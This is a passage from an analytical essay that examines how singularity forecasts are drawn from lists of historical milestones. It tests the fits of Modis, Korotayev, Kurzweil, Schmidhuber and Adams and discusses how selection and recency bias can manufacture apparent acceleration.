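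In their model there are *M* elements, and a combination of *i* of them succeeds with a weight of α to the power *i*, where α is between 0 and 1, so large combinations succeed less often than small ones. Adding up all the combinations gives (1 + α) to the power *M*, minus 1. For example, with three elements and an α of a half, the single elements contribute 1.5, the three pairs 0.75 and the one triple 0.125, for a total of 2.375, or 1.5³ − 1. Once there are many elements, each new one multiplies the rate of innovation by about 1 + α.

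If time is continuous, then the rate of milestones grows in proportion to its own square, so when milestones come twice as fast, their rate rises four times as fast. The solution is a hyperbola with *C* = 1/β, where β is the natural logarithm of 1 + α. Bellina and colleagues find a β of 0.513 for Modis's list and 0.608 for Panov's.

This account is more precise than Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. It shows that a simple process could generate the curve, but it is not evidence that one did. Bellina and colleagues say they allowed every combination of elements because they know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones. Since the elements are the milestones themselves, the fall of Rome and an asteroid collision would have to be ingredients for later innovations. Bellina and colleagues also reject the idea that the population curve comes from the same process. In their account,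 population grows through pairs of people, and the number of people follows a hyperbola, whereas for milestones the rate does.

They also warn that the model reaches a singularity, becoming infinite at a finite date, only in its continuous version. If time moves in fixed steps, such as years, its values grow enormous but stay finite at every step. They argue that because real events are discrete, the date of the singularity is a product of the approximation, and we can learn little from it about a coming limit or slowdown.

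The warning is sound for fixed steps, but their own forecast uses shrinking ones. The rate rises by 51 per cent from each milestone to the next, so the intervals are 45, 30 and 20 years. This puts the next two canonical milestones in 2045 and 2065. Because 2065 is later than the singularity in their continuous model, they conclude that the concept of a singularity doesn't apply to the discrete one. But the next intervals are 13, 9 and 6 years, and the whole infinite series ends in about 2103. The discrete model therefore also has a singularity, 45 years later than the continuous one, because intervals that shrink by a constant ratio add up to a finite total.

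The more damaging result is in their appendix, where they fit the same two lists as Korotayev and get different dates.

| List | Fitted by | *C* | Year of the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | Korotayev | 2.05 | 2029 |
| Modis | Bellina and colleagues | 1.95 | 2058, give or take 18 |
| Panov | Panov | 1.6 | 2004 |
| Panov | Korotayev | 1.89 | 2027 |
| Panov | Bellina and colleagues | 1.64 | 2016, give or take 3 |

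The values of *C* for Bellina and colleagues are 1/β, and Panov's follows from his estimate that each phase is 2.67 times shorter than the last. Part of the gap for Modis's list comes from a mistake. Bellina and colleagues count his ages back from 2020, although Modis counted from 2000, so they date the internet to 2015. With the ages counted from 2000, their method gives about 2038. Even then, the dates from the two lists are about 22 years apart instead of two, and Panov's list alone has yielded three dates spanning 23 years, two of them already past.

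Korotayev's constants also match better than they should. Replacing the exponent of 1.01 with 1 while keeping the constant 1.886 makes the oldest rates a quarter too high, because four billion to the power of 0.01 is 1.25. Bellina and colleagues hold the exponent at exactly 1, and in their fits the ages fall by a factor of about 2.05 per step in Modis's list and 2.55 in Panov's. Lists of 27 and 20 events would be expected to differ by roughly that much.

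### Drum, Kelly and Kurzweil

The best-known dispute about the axes began in September 2005, when the journalist Kevin Drum reviewed Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity*, a piece for Washington Monthly. He accepted most of the book's thesis about computing power but complained that the Countdown chart "cheats" because it stops about thirty years before the present. He jokingly extended the line to the previous month, found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart, and asked why they weren't.

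Drum's figure of a week follows from the constant ratio on the chart, where the interval to the next milestone is always half a milestone's age. An invention from two weeks ago must then have had a successor one week ago, and one from a day ago must have had a successor about twelve hours ago. The extended line puts infinitely many milestones just before the chart's reference date, which Drum had set to the month he was writing. Korotayev's formula moves that accumulation to 2029 and gives about one milestone every eleven years for September 2005. Drum had therefore refuted the line that ends at the present, but not every hyperbola through the same dates.

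Washington Monthly printed Kurzweil's emailed reply. He wrote that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot, partly because a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot show future dates. He said the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. Extending a trend, he wrote, requires a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, which make an exponential a straight line. He referred Drum to a chart of that kind showing how fast people had adopted new communication technologies.

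Kevin Kelly took up Drum's extension in 2006, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, and drew a broader conclusion. He argued that any log-log graph shows a singularity at time zero, which is always now. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, Kelly wrote, it would have put the singularity in 1800, and so would a chart drawn when cities first appeared. (Franklin had died in 1790, but the argument works with any observer of the time.)

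The first claim is false, because the log-log chart for the list of ten yearly events is flat right up to the present. We can test the second claim by viewing a halving list, with ages from 6,400 to 200 years, from 200 years earlier. The dates and intervals stay the same, but every age is 200 years less.

| Interval in years | Age now | Interval as a share of age | Age 200 years earlier | Interval as a share of age |
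|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 6,400 | 50% | 6,200 | 52% |
| 1,600 | 3,200 | 50% | 3,000 | 53% |
| 800 | 1,600 | 50% | 1,400 | 57% |
| 400 | 800 | 50% | 600 | 67% |
| 200 | 400 | 50% | 200 | 100% |
| not yet known | 200 | – | 0 | – |

The earlier observer gets a bent line. The old points hardly move, but the recent ones rise towards the diagonal, and the latest event can't be plotted because its age is zero. An observer who noticed the bend could straighten it by adding 200 years to every age, which would correctly place the singularity 200 years in the future. The same happens with Modis's list. Seen from 1800, the interval after the invention of zero is 73 per cent of that event's age, and the interval after the Renaissance is 93 per cent, compared with 63 and 58 per cent seen from 2000.

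So the same events do not give the same chart at every date. Kelly's claim would hold if Franklin had made his own list, adding eighteenth-century events that seemed momentous to him but that later authors dropped. He quite likely would have added such events, but then the line would result from the choice of events rather than from the axes.

A weaker version of Kelly's point, that later forecasters tend to predict later dates, has some support. Bellina and colleagues give an example from the 1960 work on world population. With data up to the year 800, Charlemagne would have wrongly forecast a singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon, with a thousand more years of data, would have wrongly forecast one only 30 years ahead.

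Kelly also argued that on ordinary axes, an exponential curve looks nearly vertical at its right-hand end wherever it stops. He reproduced drawings by Philip Winston in which the steep part looks flat each time the curve is extended by ten years. Modis made the same point about the "knee" at which Kurzweil says an exponential becomes explosive. He plotted one exponential four times with different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. An exponential grows at the same percentage rate throughout, so it has no special moment. This argument works against Kurzweil's description of the trend but not against Korotayev's, because a hyperbola has a special moment that falls on the same date for every observer.

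Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere. He compared his Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where nothing is infinite, but argued that smooth growth can still have sudden consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the same doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed far more lives. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and repeated that the charts were meant only to show past acceleration.

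Kurzweil's defence is consistent, but on his own terms the milestone chart cannot support a forecast. His rule allows a trend to be extended only if it is straight on a chart with an ordinary time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis. The milestones curve strongly on such a chart and are straight only on the log-log chart, where he forbids extending a trend. The rule is stricter than it needs to be, since Korotayev extends a log-log line beyond the present by counting the years to 2029 instead of the years before today. But anyone who does this accepts a formula that gives an infinite value at a finite date, which Kurzweil rejects.

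## How the choice of milestones can create a trend

Kurzweil's best reply to the charge that he picked the events on his Countdown chart to fit a line is to point to other people's lists. He writes that the line "does not depend on my particular selection of events", and plots fifteen lists together to support this, including those of the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The points scatter because the compilers chose different events and dates, but they follow the same downward path. Most of the compilers had no theory of acceleration to defend. Sagan and the museum, for example, were trying to give people a sense of how long ago things happened.

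Using fifteen lists is a good answer to the charge that one man cherry-picked his data, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all the compilers share, such as remembering less of the distant past. There are also fewer than fifteen independent lists, because several depend on one another.

### Where the fifteen lists came from

Modis collected fourteen of the fifteen lists. He had started with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, but critics said the choice could be biased, so he looked for lists by other people. He kept twelve and added one list of his own. He reports 302 dates, although the thirteen lists he prints contain 283. A reviewer of his paper then told him about the fourteenth, a list of 13 "critical transitions" by Richard Coren. Kurzweil labels the fifteenth "Modis 2003".

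In 2006 Modis criticised Kurzweil for using these data without checking their quality or estimating their uncertainty. He wrote that the 2003 list is the average of thirteen of the others, so it adds no evidence. According to Modis, another source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class, and two more, Modis's own list and one by the biochemist Paul Boyer, were "heavily biased" by the other twelve. These criticisms are fair, but they also apply to the canonical milestones, which Modis derived from the same data and still uses.

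Boyer had sent his events without dates, and Modis dated them. Modis also supplied the precise years for Sagan's list. "First humans" and "widespread use of stone tools" appear in both lists with the same wording and the same dates, 2.6 million and 1.7 million years ago. The match is no evidence of when these things happened, because Modis dated both lists.

The recent end of the timeline depends even more on Modis. Seven of the thirteen lists have no dated event in the last 10,000 years, apart from an entry for the present in two of them. Only Boyer's list and Modis's own have dated events in the last 300 years, and Modis chose the dates in both. The two latest milestones, 50 and 5 years before 2000, come only from his list. He says he added it partly because the other authors had neglected the twentieth century. He had collected other people's lists to avoid accusations of bias, but he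 had to rely on his own choices for the period that matters most to a forecast.

Sagan's list is the only one that covers the whole range with dates, but its format distorts it. Sagan scaled 15 billion years down to one calendar year, so a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. Modis noticed that in places Sagan seems to be reporting what happened in each slot of the calendar. The printed dates support this. Fifteen entries in a row, from the first worms to the first hominids, are one calendar day apart, and the eleven entries from the first dynasties of Sumer and Egypt to the present are one second apart. The intervals shrink between these two runs, as Sagan moves from days to hours, minutes and seconds. The list therefore shows no acceleration over the last 4,800 years, but this isn't good evidence for a steady pace, because Sagan was filling slots.

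Kurzweil's own chart may also overlap with the fifteen lists. Six of its labels (class Mammalia, superfamily Hominoidea, family Hominidae, genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*) closely match entries in Coren's list, which suggests a common source.

### Making the canonical milestones

To combine the lists, Modis sorted the dates into time buckets that widen logarithmically into the past. He chose the buckets so that each one received a single cluster of dates, and he used the peak of each cluster to date a canonical milestone. Kurzweil describes this as removing the "noise" from the lists. Modis argued that many dates must be common to most of the sources, so combining the lists reduces the error. He denied that the buckets were arbitrary, saying that the choice became obvious once he plotted the dates on ordinary axes with buckets of various sizes.

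However, the buckets make the spacing regular before anyone fits a curve. Suppose their boundaries are at 100, 200, 400, 800 years ago and so on, with one milestone in each bucket. Two neighbouring milestones can differ in age by any factor up to four, but over ten buckets the ages must grow by an average factor of between 1.85 and 2.16 per step, whatever happened in history. A roughly constant ratio is enough to produce a hyperbola. Wider buckets would give fewer milestones and a larger ratio. Modis took the data into account when he placed his buckets, so the effect is a strong tendency rather than a certainty.

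The table sets the dates in the thirteen printed lists beside the canonical milestones. It leaves out three entries that stand for the present.

| Years before 2000 | Dates in the thirteen lists | Canonical milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion or more | 14 | 2 |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 69 | 3 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 62 | 3 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 24 | 3 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 50 | 2 |
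| 100,000 to 1 million | 19 | 4 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 13 | 3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 17 | 3 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 10 | 3 |
| Less than 100 | 2 | 2 |

The number of dates ranges from 2 to 69, but the number of milestones stays between 2 and 4. For example, 69 dates from the early history of the Earth and the first life became 3 milestones, while 2 dates from Modis's own list became 2.

The dates crowd towards the present even without the buckets. The raw lists have one date per 130 million years in the second row and one per 90 years in the row for 100 to 1,000 years ago, and the density rises at every step between them. The buckets added the regularity that makes the fitted curves look so impressive.

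Modis also grouped entries by date rather than by event, so a single event can contribute to more than one cluster. For example, the compilers date the control of fire anywhere from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago, and two canonical milestones lie within that range. He could have avoided this by matching the entries that describe the same event and then averaging their dates.

### A steady pace that looks like acceleration

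In a hypothetical history, one important event happens every ten years for 10,000 years. A chronicler at the end of this period records five events from 10 to 100 years earlier, five from 100 to 1,000 years earlier, and five from 1,000 to 10,000 years earlier.

| Years ago | Events that happened | Events recorded | Share recorded | Average interval on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 18 years |
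| 100 to 1,000 | 90 | 5 | 5.6% | 180 years |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 900 | 5 | 0.56% | 1,800 years |

The intervals on the list shrink a hundredfold towards the present, even though the pace never changed. On a log-log chart, the average intervals would lie on a straight line at 45 degrees, as they would under real hyperbolic acceleration.

The false trend appears only because the chronicler recorded a smaller share of the older events. If the chronicler had recorded one event in nine from every stretch, the list would still be incomplete, but it would show no trend. The stretches would have 1, 10 and 100 recorded events, with an average interval of 90 years in each.

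Modis's buckets would have the same effect on a complete record of these events. With boundaries at 10, 20, 40 years and so on up to 10,240, and a milestone in the middle of each bucket, the milestones' ages would be 15, 30, 60 years and so on. The intervals between them would halve at each step toward the present. An incomplete record will contain some clusters by chance, although a perfectly even one has none to find.

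How the chronicler chooses the five events also matters. If the chronicler picks the most important ones, each old milestone is the top event out of 180 and each recent one the top event out of about two. The old milestones should then be much more important than the recent ones, which conflicts with Modis's equal-importance assumption. If Modis could measure importance and show that the milestones are equal, he would have a good answer to this version of the objection. That answer wouldn't work if the chronicler had lost most of the old records and listed whatever survived, because the surviving events could be of any importance.

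### Why the distant past gets fewer entries

At least four things could reduce the share of old events on a real list, and they don't all affect the same periods.

Lost evidence matters most for the period before writing existed. Inventions in wood, hide or speech leave few traces, and fewer survive from earlier periods, so even an unbiased compiler would list fewer of the older ones. The anthropologist Phillip Tobias, whose list is one of the thirteen, dates the "earliest known" fossils and stone remains, but he puts spoken language at 2.3 million years ago with the note "as here inferred". Boyer's entry for spoken language, in the version that Modis dated, is 1.3 million years later. Lost evidence does not explain the shrinking intervals since 1800 well, because the nineteenth century left a huge written record.

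Recency bias, the tendency to record recent events in finer detail than distant ones, can affect periods with plentiful records. Researchers who rank historical figures have run into it repeatedly. Simonton's *Select Publication Abstracts* describes a 1976 study of a ranking of eminent creators and leaders. Catharine Cox had earlier found a correlation between their intelligence and their eminence. Simonton found that the correlation was an artefact of unreliable data and especially of "time-wise sampling bias", meaning that the sample did not represent different periods equally well.

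Charles Murray faced the same problem in *Human Accomplishment*, an inventory of major figures and events in the arts and sciences from 800 BC to 1950. He drew on reference books and counted a person as significant if at least half of the qualified sources for a field mentioned them. According to nomagicpill's *Analysis and review of Murray's Human Accomplishment*, Murray discusses the extra recognition that recent work gets, which Simonton calls "epochcentric bias", and argues that stopping in 1950 avoids the worst of it.

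An early cut-off removes the steepest part of the bias but leaves the rest. Suppose that the attention reference books give to a year is inversely proportional to its age. Books written in 2000 would then give 1950 three times as much attention as 1850 and eleven times as much as 1450. Modis and Kurzweil have no such cut-off, and the last of the canonical milestones is only five years older than the chart's reference date.

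Prospect's *The DWEMs are back* (2004) also criticises Murray's sources, because only three of his 167 reference books predate the Second World War and reputations change over time. Shakespeare's reached its present height only between the 1780s and 1830, according to the critic George Steiner. First Things' *Accomplishment––or Fame* calls the selection of names the greatest weakness of Murray's book. In Murray's defence, nomagicpill points out that a book published in 1930 leaves out everything from 1930 to 1950. But researchers could still use such a book to compare the attention given to the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries.

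A compiler's field and culture can make a list appear to speed up or slow down. The physicists John Barrow and Joseph Silk, who wrote about the early universe, included several steps in the formation of the solar system. Their intervals from the Sun's parent cloud to the first visible life are 100, 100, 300, 400, 900, 1,000 and 1,000 million years, so their list slows down over almost four billion years. Three of the thirteen lists cover only primates and human evolution, and they supply 60 of the 283 dates. Culture could have a similar effect in historical times. A compiler who relies mainly on European reference books will probably find more entries after 1450, even if China or India had achieved just as much in earlier centuries.

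Unlike omission, grouping keeps the old events on the list but gives them a shared date. Modis has one entry 5,000 years ago for the wheel, writing, archaic empires and large civilisations, and his next entry is 2,500 years ago. Sagan has five entries in that gap, including the alphabet, Hammurabi's laws, and bronze and iron metallurgy. Modis lists three milestones in the last hundred years, but he could also have used Sagan's entries to divide the 2,500-year interval.

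### Schmidhuber's halving intervals

Schmidhuber's timeline shows how much freedom a compiler has in choosing milestones. He calculates the years in his table by counting back from 2040 by a human lifetime of 80 years multiplied by successive powers of two, so the intervals between them halve as they approach 2040.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate year | Some of the events Schmidhuber lists |
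|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Sumer, writing |
| 32 | 500 BC | Greek democracy and science, major Asian religions |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic culture |
| 8 | 1400 | Largest empire ever, guns, Renaissance, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
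| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, germ theory |
| 1 | 1960 | Computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

He allows an error of "not much more than 10 percent" for each date. For 1400, that gives a range of roughly 1336 to 1464, which excludes the start of the Reformation in 1517.

A margin of 10 per cent on either side covers about 29 per cent of a logarithmic timeline. If ten candidate events were scattered at random on that scale within each doubling of age, at least one would fall within the margin 97 per cent of the time, and all eleven rows would have a match about 70 per cent of the time. Ten is a low estimate for the number of important events in some of these periods, so the match is not surprising.

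At the end of the sequence, Schmidhuber even had a date before he had an event to put there. The row after the last one in the table would fall in about 2020, and in his first paper he wrote only that this point would be reached in a few years. Schmidhuber (2006) added a prediction that by then many computers would have more raw computing power than human brains. In both papers, the entry for 2000 also includes a mathematical theory of universal artificial intelligence, which is his own field, and he asks whether people will later consider it a milestone.

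Schmidhuber tells readers to take his list with a grain of salt, because he was born in 1963, would like to witness the limit in 2040 and may have noticed only the patterns that suit him. His earlier paper *The New AI* calls extrapolating from the greatest moments in computing history a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking".

If the pattern comes from memory instead, as he suggests it might, the events of two to four lifetimes ago would take up about as much space in history books as those of four to eight lifetimes ago. This is the chronicler's rule from the example above, with a factor of two instead of ten. A history written in any century would then show halving intervals, whatever the true pace of change.

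Schmidhuber illustrates this with an imaginary historian in 1525, who might have noticed that Western printing (around 1444) came 48 years before the European discovery of America, which came 24 years before the Reformation. If the intervals kept halving, history would have converged in about 1540. He adds that Kurzweil's list-makers are all contemporary and presumably share a bias. This is the best answer to the fifteen lists, because adding more lists from the same period cannot remove a shared bias. But the historian is invented, so the example shows only that the effect is possible. Schmidhuber (2012) repeated the sequence and still left the question open.

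### Lanier's counter-examples

Five years before Kurzweil published the fifteen lists, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked in *Postscript Re* (2000) whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit his curves. Lanier had seen Kurzweil show slides in Atlanta that ran from the Cambrian explosion to modern technology "as if these were all of a kind".

In one of two lists that Lanier offered, a pessimist could go from Sputnik through the Apollo and space shuttle programmes to the failed Mars missions of the time and conclude that space exploration was winding down. Lanier didn't consider this a meaningful forecast, but he thought it was essentially similar to Kurzweil's arguments.

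The other list, of moral progress, runs from 1776 and the American Civil War through women's suffrage and the civil rights struggle to the movements for women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights. Lanier gives no dates for most of these. If the war is dated to 1861, women's suffrage to the 1920 amendment and the civil rights struggle to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation, the intervals from 1776 onward are 85, 59 and 34 years. Lanier recalled that in the 1960s such a curve seemed to be heading for a singularity in about 1969, which never came.

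The moral list looks convincing partly because it includes only advances. Adding setbacks, such as the end of Reconstruction in 1877, would make the series much less regular. But Lanier believed that the trends in his examples were real and that other processes had interrupted them, so his moral example is as much a warning against extending a trend as against picking points. He wrote before the fifteen lists appeared, so he could not respond to Kurzweil's reply.

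### What selection cannot explain

The choice of milestones is a poor explanation for the trend over billions of years. If equally important events had always been as frequent as Modis's list shows for the mid-twentieth century, there would have been one every 45 years during the age of bacteria, and the compilers would have missed nearly all of them, which hardly anyone would accept. From the Renaissance to the mid-twentieth century, however, the interval between milestones falls only sevenfold, and a modern compiler could easily overlook six out of seven important events from the earlier period. The objection that selection creates the trend is therefore strongest for recent centuries, which largely determine the forecasts.

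Kurzweil's defenders can also point to evidence that doesn't depend on human memory. Archaeologists date tools from the ground they lie in, and the dated tools become more varied towards the present. In one of the thirteen lists, which Modis compiled from a book edited by Göran Burenhult, the first stone tools appear 1.8 million years ago, Acheulian hand axes 630,000 years ago, Mousterian flake tools 70,000 years ago and art 35,000 years ago. The intervals between them shrink from about 1.2 million years to 560,000 and then 35,000.

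This is better evidence than a list of famous events, but somebody still chose which tool traditions to name, and older objects have had longer to decay or erode. A stronger test would count the distinct types of tool in dated layers and correct for how much has survived. Economic output is another measure that needs no list of events. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, which uses the economist Brad DeLong's estimates, its doubling time fell from 1,000 years in the first millennium to 15 years by 1975.

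Comparing lists from different centuries would be the most direct way to separate real acceleration from recency bias. The canonical milestones include three in the hundred years before 2000 and none between 1600 and 1700. If this reflects the true pace, someone listing milestones in 1700 by the same standards should also have found few in the preceding century. If it reflects recency bias, they should have found about three, perhaps the telescope, logarithms and Newton's mechanics, and the intervals between their milestones should have shrunk towards 1700. The comparison would work only for the last few thousand years, since scholars in 1700 knew almost nothing about prehistory. Henry Adams's accelerating scheme of history, from 1909, could be a later point of comparison.

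*Nova Reperta* ("new discoveries"), a set of prints from around 1590 by the Flemish artist Jan van der Straet, gives some idea of what an older list might look like. Its title page shows nine discoveries: America, the compass, gunpowder, the printing press, the mechanical clock, guaiacum wood (then a treatment for syphilis), distillation, silk and the stirrup. Modis's own list of 25 includes only America, gunpowder and the printing press, so at least some discoveries that seemed momentous in 1590 have since dropped out, as Schmidhuber supposed. But van der Straet was celebrating new things, so he would have favoured recent discoveries anyway. General histories would be a fairer comparison, because they cover both old and new developments.

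## What milestone timelines have forecast

The fifth premise, that the process will continue, is easier to test than the other four because some forecasts that depend on it are old enough to check. One of the earliest is in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay that the American historian Henry Adams dated 1 January 1909. It appeared posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919).

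### Adams's law of phases

Adams divided history into phases according to the kind of force that shaped people's thinking. A long religious phase gave way to a mechanical one in about 1600, with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes. An electric phase would follow, then an ethereal one, named after the ether that physicists then believed filled space. Adams borrowed a "law of squares" from electricity and assumed that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. If the mechanical phase lasted 300 years, the electric phase would last about 17 and the ethereal phase about 4, bringing thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

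The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends on when the mechanical phase ended. Adams preferred 1900, conceded that a physicist might choose 1870, and also tried extending the phase by a century.

| End of the mechanical phase | Its length in years | Electric phase | Ethereal phase | Final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 270 | 16.4 | 4.1 | 1890 |
| 1900 | 300 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 1921 |
| 2000 | 400 | 20 | 4.5 | 2024 |

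Adams gave "about 2025" for the last row and did not calculate the first row. He called the effect of the extra century negligible, which is true for the length of the ethereal phase but not for its end date.

A bigger problem is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 30 decades, and the square root of 30 is about 5.5, so the electric phase would last 55 years instead of 17 and the series would end in 1978. Calculated in months, the series would end in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. Schmidhuber's halving intervals don't have this problem, because half of 80 years is the same length of time in any unit.

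Korotayev credits Adams with what seems to be the first attempt to calculate a singularity from human history, but the law of squares doesn't produce one. Repeated square roots approach 1, so further phases would last 2 years, 1.4 years, 1.2 years and so on, continuing forever at about one a year. The series ends in 1921 only because Adams stopped at the ethereal phase.

His forecast was also hard to disprove. He thought the end might bring a long stationary period or a change as surprising as water turning to vapour, which covers almost anything that could have happened in 1921. He did, however, offer the scheme as an imaginary case for a physicist to improve on.

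### Two curves through the same milestones

Modis made a more testable forecast in 2002. He fitted two curves to the complexity values he had calculated from the intervals between his canonical milestones. One is an exponential, in which each milestone adds 2.1 times as much complexity as the last. The other is the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve. Both depend on the milestone's number instead of the year, so he used his equal-importance formula to convert the results back into intervals.

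| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential interval in years | Date counted from 1995 | Date counted from 2000 | Logistic interval in years | Date counted from 1995 | Date counted from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13.4 | 2008 | 2013 | 38 | 2033 | 2038 |
| Second | 6.3 | 2015 | 2020 | 45 | 2078 | 2083 |
| Third | 3.0 | 2018 | 2023 | 69 | 2147 | 2152 |
| Whole series | 25.3 | 2020 | 2025 | no end | – | – |

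The exponential series comes to an end because its intervals shrink by a constant ratio.

The table has two sets of dates because Modis has counted from two different starting points. In his 2002 paper, he counted from 2000 and put the next logistic milestones in 2038, 2083 and 2152. In later papers he gave 2033 and 2078, which fit a count from the Internet milestone in 1995. Counting from 1995 is better because his formula measures the interval from one milestone to the next.

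*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) counts from both 1995 and 2000. Modis wrote that the exponential implied more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century, which is true only if the count starts in 2000. He also wrote that such events were already overdue, which is true only if the count starts in 1995.

In the 2002 paper, the logistic fit had a confidence level of 70 per cent and the exponential fit 30 per cent. Each figure is the probability that, if the curve were correct, errors in the data would scatter the points at least as far from it as they were found to be. The figures are not the odds of one curve against the other, and they add up to 100 only by coincidence. Both fits are acceptable by that standard.

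A direct comparison favours the logistic more strongly. Chi-square, which adds up the squared gaps between the curve and the data relative to the errors, falls from 28.3 for the exponential to 20.2 for the logistic, which has one more adjustable constant. If the errors are right, a drop this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. However, the curves differ most at the recent end, and Modis had only one entry for each milestone of the last hundred years, so he arbitrarily gave those milestones the average error.

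### Who decides that nothing happened

In a January 2020 update, Modis wrote that the exponential trend had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that "we have seen none". In October 2024 he raised the number of missing milestones to five. He took their absence as support for the logistic curve, which had predicted no milestones before 2033.

Someone else might have counted several milestones after 1995. Apple released the iPhone in 2007. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and made deep learning the leading method in artificial intelligence. That same year, researchers showed that the bacterial system CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, which made gene editing much easier. If the smartphone is one milestone and the two advances of 2012 are together another, the intervals after 1995 are 12 and 5 years, compared with the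 13.4 and 6.3 years that the exponential had predicted.

One can reasonably object to these candidates because the smartphone combines the transistor and the Internet, which are already on the list, and CRISPR has so far changed few people's lives. But the accepted 1995 milestone includes the sequencing of the human genome, which also hadn't changed many lives when Modis listed it. Scientists announced the first draft of the genome only in 2000.

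Modis's treatment of social media shows how such a judgement can change. He recalls that in 2012 someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. Modis asked whether Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was. But in the table of his 2026 preprint, he names the latest milestone "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media".

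The exponential eventually fails, whichever events are included. According to the 2002 paper, it predicts that turning points would be only five days apart after 25 years, and nobody claims that dozens of events as important as the Internet have happened within a single year. So the intervals have not kept shrinking by the same ratio. This is good evidence against extending the trend literally, but it doesn't favor the logistic over other kinds of slowdown, since any of them would have avoided such short intervals. It is also weak evidence against Kurzweil, because Modis fitted the curve himself and Kurzweil had told Drum that nobody can validly extend the milestone chart.

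### Adding artificial intelligence to the list

In 2025 Modis accepted artificial intelligence as a new milestone, comparable in importance to the Internet. He dated it to 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, because his dates mark when people began to feel an event's impact, not when somebody first documented it. A different rule could have given 2012, for deep learning, or 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College established the field.

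He also shortened the list to 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, partly because the earlier ones hardly affect the fitted curve. Three of his sources come from the 2002 study, so they are too old to include the events of 2023. His other sources are a list of 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited, and one or two suggestions each from four scientists, two of them Nobel laureates. He had emailed more than a hundred laureates. The case for including artificial intelligence therefore rests on ChatGPT's list and the suggestions of four scientists.

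Modis argues that recent decades are unlikely to contain unrecognised milestones, because people recognised most milestones instantly, including the Internet and AI. His own record is a counter-example, since the October 2024 abstract still reported no new milestone and forecast the next for around 2033, but he later dated one to 2023. The transistor is another, since the *New York Times* covered its announcement in 1948 with a few paragraphs in a column of radio news.

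The 2020 update suggested that the milestone forecast for 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Modis now writes that AI came ten years earlier than forecast. If AI is the milestone, the interval is 28 years, which is closer to the logistic forecast of 38 years than to the exponential forecast of 13.4. Choosing a different event could change which forecast did better.

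| First milestone after the Internet | Interval in years | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphone, 2007 | 12 | Exponential |
| Deep learning and CRISPR, 2012 | 17 | Exponential |
| Artificial intelligence, 2023 | 28 | Logistic |
| None by October 2026 | More than 31 | Logistic |

Even the 2026 label affects the interval. Modis normally dates a cluster by averaging its entries. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and averaging that year with 2023 gives an interval of about 20 years, which is closer to the exponential.

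The revised curve puts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052. In the preprint, Modis describes it as a likely cluster of bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. Two of these fields were candidates for the 2033 milestone until AI arrived. With so many broad fields to choose from, someone will probably be able to find a suitable event around 2050.

The estimated date of the peak has also moved. In 2002 the midpoint of the logistic was at milestone 27.89, which Modis placed in about 1990 by interpolating between the milestones of 1950 and 1995. In 2025 the midpoint is at 13.75 on the shorter list, and the same interpolation between 1995 and 2023 gives about 2016. The estimated peak therefore became about 26 years later over 23 years. Both times the peak came just after the last milestone for which he had a value. Modis acknowledges that the Internet, which he had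 expected at the top of the curve, turned out to be slightly before the top.

In his preprint he says only that complexity "may be" at a historical peak, and this caution is justified. The last five of the thirteen intervals in his table are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and no interval is longer than the one before it. The intervals are shrinking by a smaller ratio than they did between the Renaissance and modern physics, but the decline from the peak appears only in the extrapolated part of the curve. If the next milestone arrives on schedule, after about another 28 years, the first clearly longer interval cannot appear until about 2080.

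### Opposite readings of 2027 and 2029

Korotayev interprets 2027 and 2029 as a turning point towards slower change, but thinks the slowdown began a few decades earlier. He cites world population and economic output, which stopped following their own accelerating trends after about 1973.

Kurzweil expects acceleration to continue well past those dates. According to Modis, Kurzweil admits that exponential trends eventually turn into S-curves but says this will happen only after the Singularity, too late to matter. Kurzweil has also long forecast that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, so he and Korotayev attach opposite meanings to the same year.

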